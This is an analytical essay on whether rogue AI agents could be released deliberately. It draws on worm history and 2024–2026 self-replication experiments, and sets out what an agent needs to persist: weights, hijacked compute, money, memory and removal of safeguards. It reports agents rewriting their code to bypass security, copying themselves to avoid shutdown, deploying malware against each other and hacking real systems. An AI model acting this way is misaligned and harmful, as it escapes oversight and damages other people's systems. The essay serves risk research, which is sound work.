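In 2003 somebody released the Welchia worm to patch vulnerable machines. It spread without the owners' permission, but unlike most worms, it contained a routine for shutting itself down. *Strategies of Computer Worms* includes a decoy computer's log of Welchia traffic from August 2003 to February 2004, which shows the traffic falling abruptly when the routine took effect.

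A helpful purpose doesn't make a worm safe. Much of the harm from the Morris worm and Slammer came from copies using up processors or network connections as they spread, and a worm that installs patches also has to spread. Shoch and Hupp's worm crashed 100 machines even though it had a useful purpose and the owners' cooperation. An AI agent launched to do good could likewise cause harm through the steps it takes to keep running, such as occupying other people's computers, regardless of what it does there.

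A helpful worm can be designed to put less strain on the network. CRClean, an "anti-worm" aimed at Code Red II, did not search for targets. It waited until an infected machine attacked it, then removed Code Red II from that machine and installed itself in its place. Its author never released it, but as Bostrom and colleagues' model predicts, one person's restraint did not prevent somebody else from later releasing Welchia.

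### How the outbreaks ended

Defenders usually beat a worm by repairing the flaw it used. Within 12 hours of the Morris worm's discovery, researchers at Berkeley had published temporary measures against it, and by the following evening they had released patches for all the flaws. Some sites received the news late because they had disconnected from the internet for protection.

Guan and colleagues argue that patching has worked so far because each worm carries a fixed set of methods chosen by its author. Once defenders close those routes, the worm has no other way to spread. This seems to explain why worms eventually die out, but patches prevented fewer outbreaks than one might expect. Microsoft had patched Code Red's flaw more than two weeks before the worm appeared. A patch for Slammer's flaw had been available for about six months before its outbreak, and one for the flaw that both WannaCry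 and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before theirs.

The best data on how people respond to a worm come from Code Red. Between late July and late August 2001, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day to see whether their owners had patched them. Despite heavy news coverage and a public warning that the worm would return on 1 August, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July. It climbed from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak began.

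Staniford and colleagues' estimate, based on how fast the worm spread, was more favourable. They found that K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour in the August outbreak. A worm that guesses addresses at random finds victims in proportion to how common they are, so this drop implied that slightly under 40% of the original number of vulnerable machines remained. Moore and colleagues' figure is the better guide to patching because they tested the machines directly. Some owners may have disconnected or shielded a machine without installing the patch, which would also have lowered K.

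A second outbreak occurred even with the more favourable figure. In the equation, a lower *K* slows the worm, but *a* still approaches 1 as long as *K* is above zero and nobody cleans the infected machines. To end an outbreak, defenders have to remove copies faster than the remaining copies spread. With Mirai, internet providers helped by telling customers their devices were infected and restricting their connections to a short list of safe sites.

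### Where the comparison breaks down

Worms followed fixed procedures and had no goals of their own. Slammer went on sending copies into networks it had already filled, because its 376 bytes included no code to detect the problem or change what the worm did. Some worms could receive new parts after release. Hybris looked for new modules in online newsgroups and checked that they were genuine, but a person still had to write them. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech security researcher who studied Mirai, told Engadget that the worm worked on many kinds of device, but that people had to do at least some work to prepare it for each new type of processor.

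An AI agent could do this work itself, as researchers have begun to show with worms that use language models to choose their attacks. If an agent can find a new way in each time defenders close an old one, a patch will block one method of attack without stopping the agent. Defenders have little experience with such outbreaks. An agent with a goal could also stay quiet to avoid detection, whereas most worms drew attention by spreading as widely as they could. Bailey expects ordinary precautions such as patching, good passwords and isolating machines to remain useful, since even a capable agent would struggle against well-protected devices.

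None of these worms came close to threatening humanity. They damaged computers and the services that depended on them, and people could repair or replace both. The history of worms supports the claim that people will release programs they cannot recall, but it is not evidence that such a release could be catastrophic. Whether releasing an AI agent could be catastrophic depends on what capabilities it has beyond those of a worm.

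One advantage worms had over AI was their small size. Slammer could fit a complete copy of itself into a single packet and run on any machine with the right flaw. A capable language model takes up many gigabytes and needs much more powerful hardware, so an agent that had to carry its own model could spread to far fewer machines.

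## What a released agent needs to survive, and what experiments have shown

A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A small model with nine billion parameters stored at four bits each is about 4.5 gigabytes, around 12 million times the size of the Slammer worm. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take half an hour to send it. An agent that carries its own model will therefore spread more slowly than a worm and leave more for defenders to notice. But the launcher can take as long as they like to install the first copy.

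The agent also needs a computer, a way to pay for or steal computing time, and a memory. To outlast its first machine, it must copy itself and avoid removal. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), sorts the necessary abilities into four groups: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there. The launcher can handle the first installation, but the agent must do the rest itself once that help stops.

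### A model that will do the task

The launcher needs a model that is capable enough and doesn't refuse, and refusals are the easier problem. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that almost any method a web search turns up for removing a model's safeguards will work, which his company learned in a project with the research group FAR.AI. The launcher may not need to remove them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of how criminals use AI, describes an attacker who abandoned a censored model for an uncensored version, which did the task without question. Other attackers mostly told the model they had permission.

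Capability is harder to obtain. A model that fits on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, tends to lose track of what it has found, repeat methods that have failed and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built an experimental worm around such a model and compensated for these weaknesses with an elaborate agent program. The program divided each attack into phases, showed the model only the information relevant to the current phase and looked up technical facts the model had never learned. The team concluded that small models already reason well enough to run a worm and had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information.

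If that is right, much of a released agent's ability could come from software that somebody has to write, and downloading the same model would not be enough to reproduce the worm. Guan and colleagues withheld the important details for this reason. Withholding them would no longer offer protection if someone published a comparable program, because others could copy it as easily as Auto-GPT.

### Renting a model or carrying one

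A launcher can avoid the problem of weak models by renting a strong one from an AI company. The agent program can then run on almost any computer and send its questions to the company's servers. Most agents built on OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, worked this way in early 2026. Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook* (2026) points out that this gave Anthropic and OpenAI a "kill switch", since an agent can't do anything without its model's answers. A company can also train its model to refuse to help, and ChaosGPT's second agent did refuse.

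Renting access to a model makes copying much easier, however. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents whose character and goals are contained in a few text files. It argues that such an agent could reproduce by copying those files and the open-source program that reads them, without touching any weights. The essay doesn't present this as a likely existential threat, but predicts that these agents would cause harm similar to that of computer viruses and be about as hard to shut down. Copies whose files happened to make them better at spreading would become more common, so the problem could grow quickly once it started. In a comment on the essay, its author expects early agents of this kind to depend on a leading company's hosted model.

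That dependence is their main weakness. The company sees every request and can look for other accounts sending similar ones, so it could quickly cut off thousands of copies. An agent might respond by stealing other customers' login details, a possibility Anthropic's researchers raised, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. It would then keep running if any one account were closed, but it would still need at least one company that failed to recognise it.

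An agent that runs on open weights doesn't have this problem. Guan and colleagues call refusals and usage limits on commercial platforms "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. Such an agent is somewhat less capable and has to copy much more data, but it can be stopped only at the machines it runs on.

| How the agent gets its model | What each new copy needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
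| Rents it from an AI company | Text files, an agent program and a working account | The AI company, and whoever hosts the agent program |
| Runs open weights on rented computers | Text files, an agent program and gigabytes of weights | The computing provider |
| Runs open weights on hijacked machines | The same, and a way to break in | The machines' owners and their internet providers |

The launcher could also combine these methods, for example by renting the best available model and keeping open weights in reserve. The third method is the most attractive to someone who wants an agent that nobody can stop, and the experiments of 2026 mainly examined that method.

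### Computing power

The person who launches the agent can buy or rent its first computer. The Toronto worm's model needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a type that providers and companies use in large numbers. The agent must find any further processors itself, and most of the machines it breaks into won't have one; only five of the 33 machines on the team's test network did. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their requests to a copy that had a processor, and if that copy became overloaded or went offline, the worm redirected the requests to another. An agent built this way can spread to a great many machines that lack a suitable processor, but the small number that have one limits how much it can run its model.

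Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated whether an agent could run without powerful computers. The two Anthropic researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each. They split Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, across the boxes, so that each ran two of the layers through which the model processes text. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word) a second, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes.

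According to the same report, the researchers installed the model on the boxes themselves. The test therefore shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model together, but not that an agent could set them up to do so. The boxes were also on one local network, whereas a released agent might have to combine devices in different homes. Those devices can lose power or go offline. If each of 15 boxes is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time. The agent would need spare boxes, which it couldn't then use to run more copies of itself.

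Zhou and Freeman estimated that an agent controlling a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which had more than two million hijacked devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, at 15 devices per copy. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the copies' combined output would at most match that of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 processors. That is little computing power compared with Bengio's example of a training cluster, which had 10,000 processors. It might be enough for fraud or break-ins that can proceed slowly, but it seems poorly suited to research into new weapons or other work that needs one very capable model running quickly.

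Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but somewhat exaggerated. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports his view that running an AI model on cheap televisions is not a major threat in itself. That is a fair assessment of the television boxes, but an agent might use them only until it could break into a data centre. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

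### Money and stolen access

A launcher can pay for an agent's first months in advance, and leaving more money gives the agent longer to find an income. If a server costs $60 a day and the launcher leaves $6,000, the agent can run for 100 days without earning anything, or for 200 days if it earns $30 a day. Once it earns $60 a day, it can keep running for as long as the provider accepts its money. Each additional server requires another $60 a day.

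The launcher can also help the agent pass identity checks. The models that Black and colleagues tested could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled when a provider asked who the customer was. A launcher can open the account personally, though police may then trace it back to them. If the provider closes the account, the agent has to pass the next check alone or find a provider that doesn't require one.

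Zhou and Freeman suggest that an agent could pay for its computing by selling its services on a freelancing site. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also quotes them describing a possible model that "scams people for compute credits". The experiments did not test whether an agent could earn a steady income.

An agent that hijacks machines doesn't need an income, because the owners pay for the electricity and hardware. Guan and colleagues emphasise that each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra, so a worm could attack targets that no human criminal would find worth the effort. However, every owner of a hijacked machine has a reason to remove the agent, whereas an agent on rented hardware can run for a long time without annoying anyone if the bills are paid.

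### Memory

The launcher supplies the initial instructions and the agent program. The program stores the agent's memory, and the agent adds notes as it works. The Toronto worm kept separate records of the overall mission, each target machine and each suspected weakness in that machine. Its copies also shared passwords, so one could use a password another had just found.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether notes from earlier copies of an agent would help later ones set up a model on unfamiliar devices. Centrum.cz reports that passing notes from one generation to the next raised a nine-billion-parameter model's success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The model's weights did not change, but later copies avoided mistakes that earlier ones had recorded. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech researcher who studied Mirai, told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change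 its behaviour the way some worms do, and that Anthropic hadn't attempted this. Retraining may not be necessary, since better notes can change what an agent does even if its model stays the same.

Letting an agent edit its own memory also puts the launcher's plans at risk, as the case of MJ Rathbun showed. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own program several times, sometimes to get around a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to improve its code. They stopped relying on the worm's logs and checked the machines directly. An agent may similarly remove any limit that a launcher writes into its files, either by accident or because the limit interferes with its goal.

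### Early tests of copying

In one of the first self-replication experiments, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, an agent program and told them to make working copies of themselves (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). Over ten trials, Meta's model succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. When something went wrong, the agents restored missing files, closed conflicting programs or restarted the computer.

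The task was fairly easy, because the agents did not have to break into anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique on LessWrong, describes it as copying a running model to another file system in about 30 steps, using skills that language models were known to have. It also criticizes the small number of trials. In 2025 the Fudan researchers tested many more systems and found that 11 of 32 could replicate themselves. This makes it unlikely that the earlier success was peculiar to two models, but a released agent would need to do more to survive than copy itself on a machine where it already has permission.

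RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, tested more of those parts. It gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 families, each covering a skill that replication might require. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. The models were relatively good at obtaining computing power and weaker at installing themselves and staying in place.

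These results can't be combined into a probability that an agent could replicate. An agent that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten without a failure only 35% of the time. An agent that notices its failures and tries again can do much better, while one that triggers an alarm may not get another chance. The institute (AISI) thinks the consequences of autonomous replication could range from something like a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

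### Palisade's chain of computers

On 7 May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, published a study that combined several of these steps. The agents had to break into a computer over a network, install a model there and start a working copy. The Slop's *AI can hack computers and clone itself* describes a run in which Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that fits on one powerful graphics processor, spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The model received one instruction and no further human help. Palisade ended the run after two hours and 41 minutes, while the last copy was still working.

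Corsummit, another news site, reports that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts to replicate, and an older Qwen model in 6% to 19%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but these closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Opus could therefore usually start a chain, but its successor would be a Qwen model, which succeeded at most a third of the time. With a 33% success rate and only one attempt per machine, three successful copies in a row would happen about 4% of the time. A chain can last much longer if each copy can try several machines.

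Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate and aimed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected the agents to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, took the results as a sign that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The study supports a narrower claim, that a model small enough to run on one processor can sometimes carry out the whole replication sequence when its targets are already vulnerable.

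### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues gave their agent a larger and more varied network and let it run for much longer. They ran 15 seven-day trials on 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each trial began with one agent on one machine. The agent knew nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses, and no human intervened after the start. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025.

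On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most.

The worm succeeded mainly by trying repeatedly. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine worked, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, often after the agent had chosen a sensible method. When one copy failed, another could try the same machine with a different plan. If every attempt had the same independent 44% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Yet after a week the worm had failed to take control of about ten machines, so some targets must have been much harder than average. The number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first and then slowed, whereas Code Red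 spread exponentially.

The team also tested whether the worm could exploit flaws that became public after its model finished training. On three extra machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the agent program looked up. This is the strongest evidence that patching one flaw would not stop an AI worm. If a worm can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure, it can attack before most owners have installed the patch.

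Three features of the experiment made it easier for the worm to spread. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, whereas an agent on a real network would have to find the weak machines among many secure ones. No antivirus software or active defence was running. The researchers also wrote tools for packaging and starting a new copy, after finding that the model often made mistakes doing this by itself. With the tools, it succeeded on 88% of the machines it controlled. Someone launching an agent deliberately could write similar tools, so the third feature weakens the evidence less for a deliberate launch than for an accidental escape.

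Another limitation is that the copies in the main experiment did not install their own language model. All the agents used a shared pool of computing power so that the team could run several trials at once on a limited number of processors. In a separate test with processors attached to the target machines, the worm installed the model and started a full copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues have good evidence for both abilities, but they did not show a worm supporting itself entirely on hijacked processors for a week. Their main trials may also understate how long such a worm would take to spread.

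### Anthropic's household devices

Zhou and Freeman published their study on 12 October 2026. Besides the television boxes, they tested whether small models could set up a language model on unfamiliar hardware, which they considered a major obstacle to replication. Qwen3.5-9B installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight of nine types of hardware, including ordinary Mac computers and small robotics boards.

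Their most complete test used GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model. The model had to find devices on an isolated network, gain access, install an eight-billion-parameter model and continue from there. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Cybernews reports that it was the only open-weight model to complete the full test.

Critics question whether this counts as self-replication. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) records the objection that the model controlling the process ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model rather than copying itself. The smaller model would probably have struggled to continue alone, since Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when combining all the steps. Bailey told Engadget that the term is "somewhat of a misnomer". He expects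 a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on most devices, with instructions coming from elsewhere in the network.

For a launch, the label matters less than whether the network would survive losing any of its parts. Defenders could stop a botnet that depended on one copy of GLM-5.2 by shutting down that copy. If the botnet instead ran several copies of a capable model on different hijacked machines, shutting down one would not stop it, even if most of the devices held only a small program. Anthropic's test did not show a botnet with several copies, although the Toronto worm's design comes close to this.

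Bailey also described the break-in as trivial. According to Centrum.cz, the devices were simulated in software and could be accessed without authentication. However, some cheap boxes leave the factory equally open, and Kimwolf spread partly through them. The break-in is therefore realistic for some badly made products, but it is little evidence of how easily an AI could break into better-protected ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not demonstrated a rogue system spreading through real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

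Zhou and Freeman projected that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and said that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". The projection is about results on a simplified test, so it could come true even if no agent could survive on the internet. It was a week old when The Dispute Index updated its account on 19 October, and it could not yet be judged because its deadline was more than two months away. Canal told Engadget he would have guessed that the time to start seriously worrying was the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he did. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the scenario deserves study but that its probability is unknown, according to Mediafax.

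### Avoiding removal

The launcher can give the agent a head start by hiding the first machine, spreading copies among several providers and telling nobody. After that, the agent has to replace copies at least as fast as people remove them. If a copy takes T days to make a successor and survives L days on average, it leaves roughly L/T successors. When L/T is below one, the population shrinks. For example, if T is five days and L is three, 100 copies leave about 60 successors, and those leave about 36. If each copy survives ten days instead, the population doubles each generation.

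An agent on weak hardware has a long T. According to Centrum.cz, preparing a model on such devices takes 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a network to double in days, whereas the Slammer worm doubled in seconds. This would give defenders a chance to respond during the outbreak if they noticed it.

An AI agent that spreads between machines should give defenders something to notice. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that an AI worm has to trade stealth against speed, because sending gigabytes to each new device and passing messages between machines that don't normally communicate both leave traces. Watkins, a security specialist, told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. He considered it infeasible for a model as powerful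 as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself this way. His objection is strong for the largest models but much weaker for a 4.5-gigabyte model, which is about the size of a film. Home networks are also seldom monitored by anyone in the house, so detection there would depend on the internet provider.

The experiments leave hiding and resisting removal largely untested. The Toronto team deliberately gave their worm no means of doing either, partly to avoid creating something others could misuse. They did design surviving copies to be able to retake a machine after someone had cleaned it, which would work until the owner fixed the weakness. Someone launching a rogue agent would not have the same scruples about stealth, and an agent under attack might look for ways to hide without being told. On the other hand, the agent in these tests never faced an opponent trying to find it.

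Agents can exploit weaknesses in real networks, not only in artificial environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. This suggests that an intrusion can go unnoticed for some time. But the agents involved were among the most capable available and ran on their developers' hardware, so the incidents do not show that a small model on stolen devices would do as well.

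The proposed defences are mostly familiar. Zhou and Freeman recommend the quarantine that internet providers used against Mirai, automatic updates, and a ban on easily guessed default passwords like the one Britain has introduced. They also advise preparing for a world in which self-replicating agents "are here to stay". That advice seems sensible, since defenders can prevent most of the harm without removing every copy. A small population on neglected devices could survive for years without being able to do much.

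### Who gave the order

In the main copying tests, a human told the agent to replicate or gave it a goal that required it. BGR treats this as the big caveat in the first Fudan experiment. It is a caveat for predicting whether AI systems will escape of their own accord, but not for deliberate launch, because the launcher would give the same order. The experiments are better evidence of what a willing person could do with an agent than of what the agent would choose to do.

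A few results suggest that agents don't always need to be told to copy themselves. *Self-replication AI already can do it* (2025), a LessWrong post about the later Fudan study, describes a test in which the agent received no direct instruction to do so. The researchers had left a file on the system saying that the old version would be permanently shut down, and the agent moved itself to a safe location. The file made this an obvious response, so the test shows that an agent can infer such a step from its situation, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

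SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic put three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and asked them to convert a shared piece of software into another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and the agents ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the test to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. The malware was a tool the agents used, and a tool is much easier to copy than the model that made it. Even so, someone who recklessly launched an agent with an ordinary goal and no supervision could release self-replicating software without asking for it.

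## Whether deliberate release comes before accidental misalignment

It matters whether the first rogue AI comes from a deliberate launch or an accident, because people will face it without any experience and may be better prepared for the second. Bengio called intentional building the "fastest route" to a rogue AI, but he was counting from the moment the recipe is known and assumed that it is public. A company that discovers the recipe can have an accident with it before anyone outside has seen it.

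Bengio described accidents as arising from a broader and less well understood set of circumstances than deliberate release, and he did not say that deliberate release was the most likely route. An army preparing for cyberwar, or a company fighting for market share, might give its agents more autonomy because that makes them stronger. Launching an AI on purpose could be the fastest way for any one person to produce a rogue AI, but an accident could still happen first because many organisations are running the risk at once.

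### What the launcher's help is worth

A person who launches an agent gives it the weights, machines and money that an escaping agent would have to get for itself, so deliberate release might need a less capable model. The launcher also gives the agent a reason to stay free, which may be the biggest difference. According to Axios, the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. An agent could still come to seek survival as a by-product of other work, as Ball argues in Hyperdimensional, but a launcher can write that goal into its instructions.

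Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) helps to compare this advantage with the delay before outsiders get good models. Using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take humans, it found that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long.

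Suppose the hardest task an escaped agent must do alone would take a human expert ten hours, and a launcher's help cuts this to five. Halving the task is equivalent to 5.5 months of AI progress. This exceeds outsiders' lag behind laboratories, so they could launch a viable agent about a month before a laboratory could lose one by accident. If the help only cuts the task to eight hours, it is equivalent to less than two months of progress, and a laboratory could lose an agent before outsiders could launch one. Nobody has measured how much a launcher's help would shorten the task.

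### How long outsiders have to wait

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks, where the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Hacking ability is more relevant to a released agent than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months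 earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The gap may have widened again, though the two organisations use different tests.

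A single benchmark can give a very different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also mentions that testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade them, which would overstate the gap. Doubling Epoch's four months would give eight, which is probably better as an upper estimate than as a best guess.

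The delay also varies between releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long before each open model's weights came out a publicly available model had first reached its score. The delay was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on 3 December. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

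A laboratory can have an accident with a model before releasing it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic released the finished model in February, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks in June. Outsiders therefore got comparable weights about five months after the accident, rather than the four months measured from the release.

The wait is longer for an agent that needs a model small enough to spread through ordinary computers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors caught up with the frontier within a year. Developers can also add to the delay, as Z.ai did by at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

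An open model is cheap to run once a launcher has it. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. Someone who leaves an agent with a fixed budget might accept a weaker model to get many more attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a similar trade-off in a joint British and American evaluation. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but it helped with the work without refusing.

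### People who do not have to wait

These delays apply to someone who relies on published weights. An employee of an AI company may be able to start an agent with an unreleased model, and someone who stole the weights could do the same on other machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users gained access to the model Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions.

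Paying customers can use a closed model on the day of its release, but with safeguards that many internal tests lack. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents of 2026. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a customer, or an intruder it discovers.

Most people who avoid the delay therefore depend on someone who can stop them. An employee who uses the company's own computers has the best model and no filters, but the company can switch those computers off. Only a person who takes the weights gets both an early start and independence, and taking them is presumably much harder than subscribing.

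### The timing as two competing risks

In a simple model of the delay's effect, the first AI capable of surviving as a rogue appears inside a laboratory. From then on, accidental releases happen at a constant average rate of *a* per month. Outsiders get an equally suitable AI *L* months later, after which deliberate launches happen at a rate of *d* per month.

A deliberate launch comes first only if there is no accident during the delay, which has probability e^(−aL). After that, either event could come next, and the chance that it is a launch equals the launch rate's share of the total, d/(a + d). Multiplying the two gives:

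P = e^(−aL) × d/(a + d)

Suppose deliberate launches become possible six months after accidents do, and then occur at an average rate of 0.2 a month. If accidents occur at a rate of 0.05 a month, there is a 74% chance of no accident during the delay and an 80% chance that a launch then comes before an accident, so the chance that a deliberate launch comes first is 0.74 × 0.8, or 59%. If accidents are as common as launches, it is 0.30 × 0.5, or 15%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

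| Delay in months | a = 0.05, d = 0.2 | a = 0.2, d = 0.2 | a = 0.01, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 27% | 49% |
| 6 | 59% | 15% | 47% |
| 12 | 44% | 5% | 44% |

A delay of a few months before outsiders can launch an AI matters a lot if accidents are frequent, but hardly at all if accidents and deliberate releases are both rare. With a six-month delay and a deliberate release rate (d) of 0.2 per month, the two routes are equally likely to come first when there is about one accident every fifteen months. Even a very large number of willing launchers can't fully make up for the delay, because an accident may happen before they can start. If accidents occur at a rate of 0.2 per month, the chance of that is 70%.

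The launcher's help shortens the effective lag, L. For example, help worth four months of progress reduces a six-month lag to two months. If the help is worth more than the lag, outsiders get the head start and the roles in the model are reversed.

Insiders and thieves with early access also make it more likely that a deliberate launch comes first, though perhaps not by much. If they launch agents at a rate of 0.02 from the start, the probability rises from 15% to 21% if accidents are common, and from 59% to 63% if they are rarer.

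But publishing a model's weights also lets careless users cause accidents. If they did so at a rate of 0.2 after the delay, the 59% would fall to 33%. Real rates would also change over time, since a frightening accident might make laboratories more careful, and the number of possible launchers would probably keep growing as open models improved.

### Whether the laboratory incidents count

The model covers only accidents that produce an AI nobody can stop. Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, all in the first seven months of 2026, did not produce one. Counting them in the formula as five accidents in seven months would wrongly leave deliberate launch with less than a 1% chance of coming first.

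OpenAI's agents came closest to going rogue, because they broke into Hugging Face without any human's knowledge or approval. Axios reported that one of them entered another company's system because it held information about the test they were trying to solve. OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents, since nobody can correct an agent whose behaviour they don't know about, but the weights stayed on its machines. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, treats the attack as a sign that an AI could escape soon. The attack is good evidence that agents have some of the skills needed to escape, but much weaker evidence that they would try to stay free.

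Anthropic's incidents began with a human mistake. In exercises built by an outside partner, a Claude model was given a fictional target to hack and wrongly told that it had no internet access. Axios corrected its story to clarify that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it changed its mind and now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

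The strongest evidence for this comes from Mythos 5. The model needed an email account to publish its malicious software package, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from points in the record and added clues that the internet was real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the clues were unambiguous.

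Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time.

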